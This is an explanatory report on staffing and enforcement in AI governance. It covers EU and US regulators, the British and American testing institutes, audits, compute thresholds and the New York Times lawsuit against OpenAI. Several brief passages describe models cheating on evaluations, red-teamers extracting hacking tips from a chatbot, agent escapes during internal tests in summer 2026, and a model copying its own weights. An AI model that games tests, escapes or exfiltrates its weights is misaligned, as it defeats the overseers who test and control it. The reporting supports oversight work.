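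In an open letter to EU leaders, Pour Demain and others complain that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what companies declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about compute and evaluation results. This seems more useful than a target for total staff, since hiring more lawyers would not help the EU check training records.

The Commission has responded by proposing 38 more posts. Soares reports that this expansion depends on the EU's 2027 budget, although AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) describes it as already under way. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* also says that about 40 contract posts should open during 2027. If the Commission fills the 38 posts and nobody leaves, the two teams will have 110 people, just over half the number Voss wants.

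Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, has also pointed to support from the EU's cybersecurity agency, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Her critics have not published an example of a case the office had to drop for lack of staff, and the office has held these powers only since August. How thoroughly it tests the information from OpenAI and Anthropic will be better evidence than any of these targets.

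### National authorities

The AI Office enforces the rules for general-purpose models, for AI systems whose provider also made the underlying model, and for AI systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities cover most other systems. For example, a French regulator would deal with a French company that sells hiring software built on someone else's model. These authorities need staff who can test a finished product for errors or bias, and few of those staff need experience training frontier models.

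The EU AI Act requires each country to give its authorities enough staff with an in-depth understanding of AI. Many countries set up these authorities late, which was one reason the EU postponed its rules on high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and credit, to December 2027 and those for AI in regulated products to August 2028, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). But since 2 December 2026, national authorities and the AI Office have had to enforce a ban on systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. National authorities may ask the scientific panel for help, which could matter a great deal in a small country whose authorities have only one or two engineers.

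### Tracing a diverted chip

BIS requires a licence to export many advanced AI chips to China. Smugglers get round this by buying chips through companies in other countries. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), Grunewald and Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Their median estimate was 140,000, but it is very uncertain.

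An officer might start with the electronic records in which exporters declare each shipment's contents, value and recipient. Suppose a three-month-old trading company orders 1,000 servers, each with eight chips, for a data centre in Malaysia. Each server can draw about 10 kilowatts, so together they can draw about 10 megawatts before cooling. A building with a 2-megawatt connection could not run most of them, and the officer would have good reason to ask where they will go.

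The officer can then get serial numbers from the manufacturer, subpoena the seller's emails and payment records, and arrange an end-use check, a visit to see whether the goods are where the buyer said they would be. In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged three people linked to the US server maker Super Micro with diverting servers to China, and alleged that the scheme used dummy servers to pass inspections. Labels alone are weak evidence, so an officer is harder to deceive if they have someone switch on a sample of the machines and list their processors.

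Investigators can also work backwards from a finished product. In October 2024 the Canadian firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei AI processor and found a chip made by TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, which was not allowed to make such chips for Huawei. The chip matched a design that Sophgo, a Chinese company, had ordered from TSMC. BIS put Sophgo on its list of restricted companies in January 2025. A customs document could not have revealed the link to Huawei, because the buyer looked legitimate.

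BIS can settle with a company or send it a formal charging letter, which the company can contest before an administrative law judge. The civil penalty can reach about $374,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, and BIS can also ban a company from exporting. The Justice Department prosecutes criminal cases.

In 2023 the disk-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million for selling drives to Huawei without a licence. Seagate had decided it did not need one by considering only the last stage of its manufacturing, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also counted the equipment used at earlier stages. Bringing the case required someone who understood how hard drives are made.

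Congress gave BIS $235 million for fiscal 2026, up from $191 million the year before, though the administration had asked for about $300 million. The bureau has had fewer than 600 employees in recent years, and they control exports of goods such as machine tools and aircraft parts as well as AI chips. About a dozen export-control officers were working abroad in 2025. One covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia, according to Grunewald and Fist, although much of the suspected smuggling passes through that region.

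The new money may not add officers abroad quickly, because these posts normally go to experienced special agents, federal investigators who can make arrests. Engineers can enter more easily through licensing, where BIS needs people who can work out whether a chip exceeds the performance limits.

### State offices in California and New York

California's Attorney General can sue developers that break SB 53, but developers report incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The Department of Technology's fellowship for an AI expert is an advisory post outside the enforcement team. Attorney General Rob Bonta told Reuters in February 2026 that he was building an AI oversight programme to increase his office's expertise. It is unclear whether he or the Office of Emergency Services has hired a technical specialist to work on SB 53.

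New York's RAISE Act applies from January 2027. DIGIT will collect developers' reports, and the Attorney General can sue for penalties. By September 2026 DIGIT had hired a lawyer but had not announced a technical specialist.

Both states can use outside experts, as New York plans to do with Binghamton University. Outside experts may be enough to review a safety framework once a year, but they would be less useful when a 72-hour incident report arrives and someone has to decide that day which logs the developer must keep. A single engineer on staff in each office could make that decision, so these few posts are unusually valuable.

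### Whether rules need technical enforcers

People who want more technical staff in government often claim that rules have little effect without such staff. The Google Street View case is a good test of this claim because several data protection regulators examined the same conduct. Google's cars photographed streets and also recorded nearby Wi-Fi networks. In April 2010 Google said the cars had collected only network names and router addresses. After Hamburg's data protection authority asked to examine the data, Google checked and admitted that the cars had also recorded fragments of what people were sending.

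Britain's regulator looked at samples that July and concluded they contained no meaningful personal details. Canada's privacy commissioner sent technical experts to Google, and they found complete emails, passwords and a list of people with certain medical conditions. Britain then reopened its case and in November found a significant breach. The comparison is imperfect because the two regulators may have seen different samples, but the technical examination clearly changed the outcome.

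Good engineers could establish what Google had done, but they had less effect on the penalty. Britain did not fine Google. Hamburg fined it €145,000 in 2013, close to the legal maximum of €150,000 but trivial for a company that had made more than $10 billion in profit the year before.

Rules can also change what a company does before anyone enforces them. After the United States restricted chip exports to China in October 2022, Nvidia designed slower chips to stay within the limits. BIS tightened the limits a year later because the new chips were still very capable. Large companies with a lot to lose often follow the letter of a rule without an inspector, so the claim is too strong. It holds much better for conduct that a company hides or has not noticed, as with the Street View data.

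Vacancies can slow oversight too, though the evidence is weaker. The Pentagon office overseeing the military's responsible use of AI had filled three of its 10 authorised posts by February 2026, and 29 of 64 planned measures were incomplete in April, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). Federal auditors blamed the delays partly on understaffing. The office was also being reorganised and had other priorities, so filling the other seven posts might not have been enough to finish the work.

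Unlike Hamburg's regulator in 2013, the AI Office can recommend fines large enough to hurt any developer. But it first has to prove what happened inside a company's test environment, and the company holds nearly all the evidence.

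## Government testing institutes and outside auditors

A testing institute tries to find out what a model can do before its release or soon after, whereas a regulator usually asks for evidence after something has gone wrong. The best known institutes are the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and a smaller US body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which until recently was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Neither can fine a developer or ban a model, so they depend on others to act on their findings. They also depend on developers for access because, unlike the EU's AI Office, they can't demand a model to test.

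### What an evaluator does

Before an evaluation starts, the developer and the testers have to agree on which version of the model the testers will get, for how long, and what they may publish. AISI gets models before release under voluntary agreements with major developers, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. The version matters because a model that refuses all dangerous requests might still be able to carry them out if someone got past the refusals. AISI's researchers therefore remove many of the restrictions found in public versions, as Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* explains.

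The evaluators then choose a threat. CAISSI's official mandate, in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, is to focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. "Is this model dangerous?" is too vague to test, so evaluators need a more specific question whose importance a minister can see, such as "Can it take over a small company's network without human help?"

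Next, evaluators build the tests. For cyberattacks, engineers can set up a practice network, let the model attack it and see how far it gets. Biological weapons are harder to test for, because nobody can responsibly let a model help make one. Evaluators instead use substitutes, such as harmless laboratory tasks or questions that specialists have already answered, but a high score on those doesn't prove that the model could help make a weapon.

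Running the test takes judgement too. A model without suitable tools or enough time will look safer than it is. Evaluators also have to read the records of the model's attempts, because it can pass by finding the answer somewhere instead of solving the problem. Cheating is common enough that CAISI has published research on it.

Other evaluators test safeguards. AISI's red team, which plays the attacker, recently needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. The team shares its findings with the company, which tries to fix the weakness and reports back. Because AISI has found major gaps in every leading model it has tested, it is more useful for an official to know how long an attack took than only that it succeeded. The time gives a rough idea of how much effort a skilled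 attacker would need.

Finally, the evaluators write up the result for people who won't read the test records. They have to explain what changed since the last model, who is at risk and how sure they are.

### From a test to a minister's letter

AISI's evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview reached ministers within days. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public, because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. AISI was the only government body outside the United States that received the model for safety testing.

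The testers used two kinds of cyber test. In a capture-the-flag challenge, a model must break into a deliberately vulnerable system and find a hidden piece of text. Mythos succeeded in 73% of the expert-level challenges, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. The other test was a 32-step simulated attack on a company network. Mythos was the first model to complete it, taking over the whole network in three of ten attempts.

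Ten attempts is a small sample, so the true success rate could plausibly be from about 10% to 60%. But an attacker who can keep trying only needs to succeed once. At a success rate of 30%, five attempts would give an 83% chance of at least one success. A more serious limitation, which AISI acknowledged, is that the simulated network had no active defenders or security monitoring. The result is much better evidence about a small firm with nobody watching its network than about a bank with a security team.

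The AI Security Institute (AISI) published its findings six days after Anthropic's announcement. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* called the model a step up in a field where performance was already improving rapidly. Two days later, the technology secretary and the security minister warned business leaders in an open letter, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026), that new models were becoming capable of work that used to require rare expertise. The letter cited AISI's testing and urged businesses to improve their basic security and prepare for incidents, according to Digital Watch's *AI-driven cyber threats prompt UK warning to businesses*. The following week Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, wrote to operators of essential services and cited both the evaluation and the ministers' letter.

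Both letters cite the test, but it is harder to show that the test caused them. Anthropic's announcement had already caused alarm, and ministers might have written to businesses without the test. The published evaluation can't explain why Anthropic restricted the model, because the company did so before publication. It is unclear whether AISI gave Anthropic any results before it made that decision.

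The letters also described the finding differently. Ministers told businesses that Mythos was "substantially" more capable, while Ofcom wrote that AISI had found it "incrementally" more capable of exploiting vulnerabilities than any model it had assessed before. A network operator who read both might not know whether to spend more on security this year. Evaluators can prevent some of this confusion by writing a sentence for officials to copy, including the numbers and the main limitation.

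AISI had a more visible effect in November. Its recruitment advertisement, *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, tells applicants that the institute has direct lines to the prime minister's office, and that seems to be true. *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (De Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) warned, with high uncertainty, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. Burnham quoted this conclusion to a parliamentary committee on 30 November, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

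Burnham also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and said AISI would publish details of new international standards before the G20 summit in Miami (10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*). He had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind that weekend, so AISI was not his only source. In its letter, AISI gave a judgement about where the whole field was heading, which is easier for a prime minister to use than a single test score.

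### The British and American institutes

| | AISI (UK) | CAISSI (US) |
|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | More than 100 in June 2026 | Unclear, probably a few dozen at most |
| Annual budget | About £66 million ($88 million) | $10 million |
| Pay for technical staff | £65,000 to £145,000 in 2025 advertisements | Normally no more than $197,200 |
| Nationality | Can hire foreigners | Normally US citizens only |
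| Leadership in late 2026 | Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, directors | Arvind Raman, acting director |
| Power to demand or ban a model | None | None |

The British budget figure comes from Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion article, but it is consistent with ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), which puts the American budget at about an eighth of the British one. IFP, a US think tank, gives CAISI's operating budget as $15 million. That is still a small budget. If each employee cost $250,000 a year, including benefits and overheads, $10 million would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing.

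The British government allocated AISI £240 million in its 2025 Spending Review, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*, and promised another £120 million in October 2026, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. In the United States, a bill to make CAISI permanent would give it $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, Republican congressman Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will need closer to $100 million, FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports.

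Staff numbers are less certain. In June 2026 the AI Security Institute said it had more than 100 technical staff, but The Indian Express had recently counted roughly 100 employees in total.

Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress that evaluators are hard to recruit because they could easily earn more in the private sector. Britain surely has the same problem, and the top salary advertised by its institute, AISI, in 2025 was worth about $193,000, slightly less than the usual American ceiling. AISI is still much bigger than its American counterpart because it has the money for more posts and can recruit abroad. The head of its red team, for example, is a 25-year-old American who chose London over a technology job in San Francisco.

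AISI's leadership changed less abruptly, which may also have helped. Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, was interim director in June, and de Zoete had taken over by early September. At the end of that month Jade Leung, who had helped set up the institute, stepped down as chief technology officer for personal reasons and became vice-chair (Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026)).

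The American centre lost two directors within about three months. Collin Burns lasted only days in April, and his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported that the head of NIST, the centre's parent agency, would take over temporarily. In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A White House official blamed problems coordinating with the Commerce Department.

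Critics told ABC News they feared officials might alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. The fear of suppression has some basis, because by June 2026 there were reports that CAISSI had received orders to stop publishing its evaluations of frontier models. The Office of Senator Budd (2026) wrote to two White House officials about these reports. In late November the centre's website still listed an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in mid-June, so the halt may have come later than reported or may not cover Chinese models. Either way, an American evaluator's work might now reach only a few officials.

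AISI publishes, but Byrne (2026) complained in the *Business and Trade Committee meeting* that it took almost two months to answer his parliamentary committee's request to meet and then proposed a date when MPs would be away.

Neither institute seems to have many vacancies. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) listed eight openings, at least half of which only invited expressions of interest. *NIST's CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities* (Smith, 2026) reports that CAISI made a similar appeal to AI experts in March. AISI's extra £120 million makes it the better prospect for someone who can work in London.

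### When a developer withholds a model

AISI relies on companies to give it access to their models voluntarily, and they can withhold it. On 1 September 2026, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 for approved partners without first giving AISI access, though similar organisations in the United States did get access. This was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

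Anthropic may not have made the decision entirely on its own. The Indian Express mentions reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until a US review was complete. Yet the Cabinet Office said AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release that same month (LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'*), so the restriction either was incomplete or came too late to stop that test.

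By 12 October AISI was testing new models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said he was very confident that AISI could test the latest generation. He acknowledged, though, that no arrangement was certain to last while Britain relied on another country's technology. He didn't say whether AISI had received Mythos 5.1.

An institute in this position has an incentive to be gentle, since a harsh report might lose it access to the next model. There is no good evidence that AISI has softened a finding, and it has published some alarming ones. A legal right to test models would remove that incentive, at least for models sold in Britain. The government's planned amendments to a cybersecurity bill are narrower, covering the reporting and review of serious AI incidents and near misses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New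 AI Security Plans*.

### Audits required by law and audits promised

New audit duties could create jobs for evaluators outside government, but there is little sign yet that anyone has hired because of them. The strongest duty is in Illinois, where SB 315 requires covered developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. That will create work for auditors, but companies have little reason to pay for it in 2026.

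California's auditor registry should have less effect on hiring. It can help a company find an auditor, but neither the registry nor SB 53 requires the company to use one.

The accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 provides for external auditors, but it is voluntary. According to ABC News, the administration hasn't said how it will monitor compliance. A company could keep its promise by hiring specialists to test its models, or by paying an accounting firm to check that it followed its own procedures. The second option would create very few jobs for people who understand AI.

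Anthropic and OpenAI have made a more ambitious promise, to let outside evaluators work inside the companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed to this in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would do the same. Embedded evaluators could be valuable because the agent escapes of summer 2026 happened during internal tests, which an institute that receives a finished model would never see. It is unclear whether either company had appointed any by early December.

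The effect of this promise depends on who pays the evaluators, whether they can publish without permission, and whether the company can send them away. US bank regulators have long stationed examiners inside the largest banks. Those examiners work for the government, and the banks can't refuse them. An evaluator who is there at the company's invitation has a weaker position. Anyone offered such a job should ask to see these terms before accepting.

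Even if all these audits go ahead, they may create few jobs. Suppose ten developers need an annual audit, and each audit takes five people three months. That is enough work for about 12 full-time auditors. Much of the work would probably go to organisations that already test models for developers, such as the nonprofit METR in California and Apollo Research in London. Embedded evaluators could add more jobs, since they would presumably stay all year.

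### Moving between institutes and companies

Many of the people best able to test frontier models learned to do it at the companies that make them. Leung led the governance team at OpenAI before joining AISI. The institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Someone who has trained models is more likely to notice that a test was too easy or that a developer's explanation doesn't fit the records. An institute that refused to hire from industry would have to get much of this knowledge from the companies it was testing.

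People also move from government to AI companies. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the American institute, joined Anthropic in 2025. Rishi Sunak, who created the British institute as prime minister, became an adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft the same year. He still seems to support outside testing, and told The Indian Express that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework". But an evaluator who hopes to work for a developer has a reason to describe its model favorably, and one who has tested a rival's unreleased model knows things the developer would like to learn.

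The conflict is sharpest when someone holds both jobs at once. In September 2026 the chair of the Commons science committee wrote to Narayan about Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister. Clifford had accepted a global lobbying role at Anthropic and planned to remain chair of ARIA, a public body that funds research, much of it involving AI. Her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), called this a clear conflict of interest. She asked whether the government would ever consider a conflict too serious to manage by having the person step aside from particular decisions.

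Past work for an AI company can also lead to removal from a government post. The White House removed Burns as director of the American centre after realising that he had worked for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. It is unclear whether officials were worried about a conflict of interest or objected to Anthropic in particular. Either way, an engineer at a frontier company might now hesitate to apply for a senior post at the centre.

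US law bars federal employees from working on matters that affect their own finances or those of a company they are negotiating with for a job. After they leave, they may never represent anyone before the government on a specific case they handled, and senior officials generally can't lobby their old agency for a year. These rules don't stop an evaluator from taking a job at a company whose model they tested. In Britain, former ministers and officials may need permission for a new job, and the government can impose a waiting period or a ban on lobbying for up to two years, though these rules don't have the force of law. Sunak received permission on condition that he did not lobby the government for his new employers.

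Outside auditors fall under neither set of rules, but they could follow a model from financial auditing. Since 2002, a US accounting firm has had to stop auditing a listed company for a year if a member of its audit team becomes that company's chief executive or chief financial officer. A similar rule would be harder to apply to AI, because a developer that lost its auditor might find only two or three others able to do the work.

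Long waiting periods could also put off the specialists that institutes most need. Institutes would deter fewer of them if they instead kept new recruits away from their former employer's models, made them sell their shares in that company, and had a second team repeat the most important tests. Kratsios wants CAISSI to attract talented people for "tours of duty", which would make these precautions more important because people on short tours know they will soon need another job, quite possibly with a developer whose model they are testing.

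## Lawyers

Lawyers who work on AI governance draft statutes and treaties, advise agencies on their powers, argue cases in court, or research unsettled legal questions. A briefing from an engineer is enough for much of this work. A briefing helps less when a lawyer has to respond before consulting an engineer, or when nobody has noticed that a question is technical.

### Four legal jobs

Legislatures employ drafters to turn a policy into text that a court can apply, and legal advisers do similar work on treaty delegations. Lawyers can also draft proposed AI laws at advocacy groups. The California Legislature's analysis of SB 53, for example, lists Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project as the bill's sources.

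Agency lawyers work out what an existing law lets their agency do. New York's legislature left independent audits out of the final RAISE Act, but it gave DIGIT, the office that will carry out the law, broad power to make rules. According to the law firm Cooley's note *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the office may consider "additional reporting or publication requirements". DIGIT could probably make developers publish how many attempts their testers gave a model. If it required outside auditors, a developer would argue that the legislature had rejected that idea, and might well win. A lawyer who understands testing might suggest a compromise in which developers publish enough of their test records for outsiders to check the results.

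The EU's AI Act poses a similar problem. Its definition of a serious incident lists harms such as death, damage to property and disruption of critical infrastructure. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission (2025) also included serious cybersecurity breaches, such as a model copying its own weights out of the developer's systems. Such a breach might not hurt anyone at first, so the Commission based its reading on the Act's separate duties to manage risks and keep models secure. To see why the breach matters, a lawyer has to know that anyone who holds the weights can run the model without the developer's controls. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27*. A developer could still ask a court to reject the Commission's reading.

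Litigators obtain evidence from the other side and question its witnesses under oath. Suppose an engineer testifies that a company can't search its training data for one newspaper's articles. A lawyer working from a prepared list may move on to the next question, but one who knows that developers usually remove duplicate text before training would ask which program found the duplicates, because it must have had some way to compare passages.

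Legal researchers study questions that no court or legislature has answered yet, such as whether antitrust law would allow competing developers to agree on safety measures. They have more time than other lawyers to consult engineers, so they can manage with less technical knowledge, but they still need enough to choose a question that will matter.

### Which parameters count

A common estimate of a language model's training compute is 6 × parameters × training tokens, where a token is a word or part of a word. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to calculate how the parameters should change.

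Suppose a developer trains a model with 1 trillion parameters on 30 trillion tokens. The model is a mixture of experts, a common design that sends each token through only some of the model's components. It uses 50 billion parameters for each token.

Counting only the active parameters gives 6 × (5 × 10^10) × (3 × 10^13), or 9 × 10^24 operations. Counting all parameters gives 6 × 10^12 × (3 × 10^13), or 1.8 × 10^26, which is 20 times as many. The choice determines whether the model exceeds the compute threshold in all three laws.

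| Law | Threshold | Active parameters | All parameters | Who could clarify the count, apart from a court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Below | Above | The Commission, in its guidelines |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Below | Above | The legislature |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | Below | Above | Probably DIGIT, by regulation |

The general rule in the Commission's guidelines is to multiply the number of passes through the model during training by the number of operations in each pass. Idle parameters add almost nothing to that total, so the answer should be about 9 × 10^24. The guidelines also give the formula 6 × P × D, where P is "the total number of model parameters". A lawyer who used it here could conclude that the model is far over the limit, but the guidelines offer it only as an approximation for some "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token.

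This is an inference, because the guidelines don't mention mixtures of experts, but another good argument supports it. The European Commission also lets developers use the chip-based calculation, which counts the work the chips did and which an AI Office official could run on training records. If developers had to count every parameter, the two approved methods would give results that differ by a factor of 20 for the same training run.

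The developer's estimate is only 10% below the EU threshold, and the guidelines allow estimates to be off by up to 30%, so the true figure could be over the threshold, at as much as 1.17 × 10^25. Developers must also count the computing they use for fine-tuning and for generating any training data that isn't publicly accessible, even if they discard most of that data.

Suppose a model of the same size generated 1 trillion of the 30 trillion training tokens, and the developer kept one sample in ten. The model would have generated 10 trillion tokens in all, at about 100 billion operations each, which adds 10^24 operations. The total is now exactly 10^25, and any fine-tuning would raise it above that. Safety tests would not add to the total, because the guidelines exclude computing that developers use only to evaluate a model.

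Even the correct total doesn't settle the model's status in the EU. A developer whose model is above the threshold can contest the presumption that it poses systemic risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. The basic duties for general-purpose models start at around 10^23 operations, so they would very likely apply here whichever total is used. Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* notes that the Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" for what a model can do.

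California's law applies to models trained with a "quantity of computing power" above 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The definition doesn't mention parameters. The natural reading is again to count the operations the developer used, which puts the invented model at less than a tenth of the threshold. New York copied this definition almost word for word, as Cooley points out, so the same reading should apply there.

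A drafter could remove the doubt by adding that only operations performed in training count. Some legislators might prefer to count every parameter, since a trillion-parameter model may be more capable than one with 50 billion, but they should choose that deliberately. A lawyer who had been told only that compute is "six times parameters times tokens" could put that formula into a statute and cover many more models than anyone intended. An engineer would probably catch the mistake if asked to review the draft.

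### Twenty million conversations

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, claiming the company had copied millions of its articles to build ChatGPT. OpenAI's defense is fair use, a rule in US copyright law that allows some copying without permission. Courts consider, among other things, whether the new use transforms the original work and whether it harms the original's market. Before the judge could apply that test, the two sides fought over how to measure what ChatGPT produces.

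The Times and other news organisations first asked for 120 million of the tens of billions of conversation logs that OpenAI had kept. OpenAI offered 20 million instead, and the plaintiffs agreed (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit*). But in October 2025 OpenAI proposed to run keyword searches on the sample and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' work. OpenAI (2025) argued that the plaintiffs had conceded that more than 99.99% of the sample was unrelated to their claims about copied outputs, which would leave fewer than 2,000 relevant conversations.

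A keyword search can find articles that ChatGPT quotes by name, but it could miss a close paraphrase that never mentions the newspaper. It also can't measure how often people use ChatGPT in place of a news site. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang rejected OpenAI's proposal in November 2025 because conversations without copied text could still be relevant to the fair use defence. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026. He accepted that users had a real interest in privacy but thought the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and a court order restricting use of the logs protected it well enough.

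The age of the logs also mattered. In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before it installed a filter to block copied text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Logs from after the filter was installed would show how well it works, but would reveal much less about what the model would produce without it.

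OpenAI says its expert found 24 cases of word-for-word copying in the 20 million conversations, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). This is a party's claim, not a court's finding. That is 1.2 cases per million, but if the sample is random, chance alone could have produced about 15 to 36 cases at the same underlying rate. At 1.2 per million, 10 billion conversations would include about 12,000 cases. OpenAI could therefore be right that copying is rare even if the publishers are right that it happened thousands of times.

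The publishers instead emphasize the number of articles they say OpenAI took, which PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* reports as 10.8 million. The publishers' request for a ruling without a trial covers only training, so a low rate of copied answers doesn't directly rebut it. The judge has to decide which count matters, though an expert can help both sides count accurately.

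The sample is also in dispute. In July 2026 the news organisations asked the court to punish OpenAI for allegedly deleting logs and concealing for two years that it had tools to search its training data and ChatGPT's outputs for their articles, according to *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* (Moreno, 2026). OpenAI denied both accusations in August. *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL* (Moreno, 2026) reports that one possible penalty would bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million conversations. OpenAI could then no longer use its figure of 24. It is unclear whether the court has ruled on the request.

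OpenAI, Microsoft and the news organisations all asked Stein in September to decide central questions without a trial. They were still waiting in early November, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). The US government has backed OpenAI's position on fair use. On 20 November, *Dems Say DOJ Flouted Procedure With OpenAI MDL Letter* (Weld, 2026) reported that several Democratic lawmakers had accused the Justice Department of breaking its own procedures when it intervened.

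This lawsuit is about payment for articles, but people harmed by an AI agent could use the same procedure to obtain a developer's logs. Their lawyers would have to ask the court to preserve the logs before the developer deleted them.

### The Institute for Law and AI

The best-known research group for lawyers in this field is probably the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), which has hubs in Washington and in Cambridge, England. According to LawAI's *Practical legal analysis for AI policy*, the organisation began in 2019 at Harvard Law School, where Christoph Winter and Eric Martínez met and launched it as the Legal Priorities Project. EA Forum's *Institute for Law and AI* dates it to 2020 and traces the idea to a student group at the law school two years earlier. That group was part of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence to choose how to do the most good. The Legal Priorities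 Project studied subjects from pandemics to the design of institutions before it concentrated on AI.

Winter teaches at the University of Cambridge and directs LawAI. LawAI's director of research, Cullen O'Keefe, previously led a policy team at OpenAI. One of LawAI's main research subjects is "law-following AI", the idea that developers should design AI agents to obey the law even when a user tells them to break it. The agent escapes of summer 2026 make the idea look more practical.

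Junior researchers in LawAI's summer fellowship work on a single legal question with a supervisor. In 2024 the fellowship lasted 8 to 12 weeks, was open to law students and postdoctoral researchers, and offered help with career plans. LawAI also has an academic fellowship, whose suggested topics include state AI laws, the EU AI Act and the testing of advanced models. *Academic Fellowship* says that applicants need not follow the institute's research agenda.

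Former summer fellows have gone on to the US Commerce Department, the EU's AI Office and the UK's AI Security Institute, according to LawAI. This suggests the fellowship can lead to government work, but the list doesn't show how many fellows took such jobs, and some might have found those jobs without it.

The influence of LawAI's research on the law is harder to trace, and it is unclear whether a legislature or court has relied on it. A citation in a judgment or committee report would be good evidence, as would wording in a statute that matched an earlier LawAI proposal. LawAI isn't among the three groups listed as the source of SB 53 in the California analysis, but that is weak evidence that its research had no influence, because a drafter can use an article without its author sponsoring the bill.

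### A law degree or an expert

An engineer can contribute to a lawsuit without a law degree. An expert witness gives the court an opinion under oath, and a consultant can privately help the lawyers choose questions and understand the answers. Outsiders can also submit a brief through a lawyer. Three computer scientists, Mike Knoop, Daniel Lowd and Douglas Schmidt, did so together in the OpenAI case. Rijo notes that OpenAI published excerpts only from briefs that supported it, so the inclusion of their brief does not show whether it persuaded the judge.

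Experts have to defend their methods as well as their conclusions. In March 2026 OpenAI asked to question a consultant who had helped the Times show ChatGPT copying its articles, and to see the prompts used for that exhibit, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT's Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026). The prompts matter because a model that copies an article in reply to a short question behaves differently from one that copies it only after someone pastes in the opening paragraphs.

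An expert in a case about police conduct used ChatGPT to research and draft his report. In September 2026, a federal court in Nevada ruled that he had to hand over the case summaries ChatGPT gave him, because he had considered them in forming his opinion, but could keep his questions and drafts private (National Law Review, *An Expert's AI History Is Not an Open Book*). The prompts in the Times exhibit seem different, because they were part of an experiment that nobody can repeat without them. Anyone who tests a model for a lawsuit should record every attempt, including the failures.

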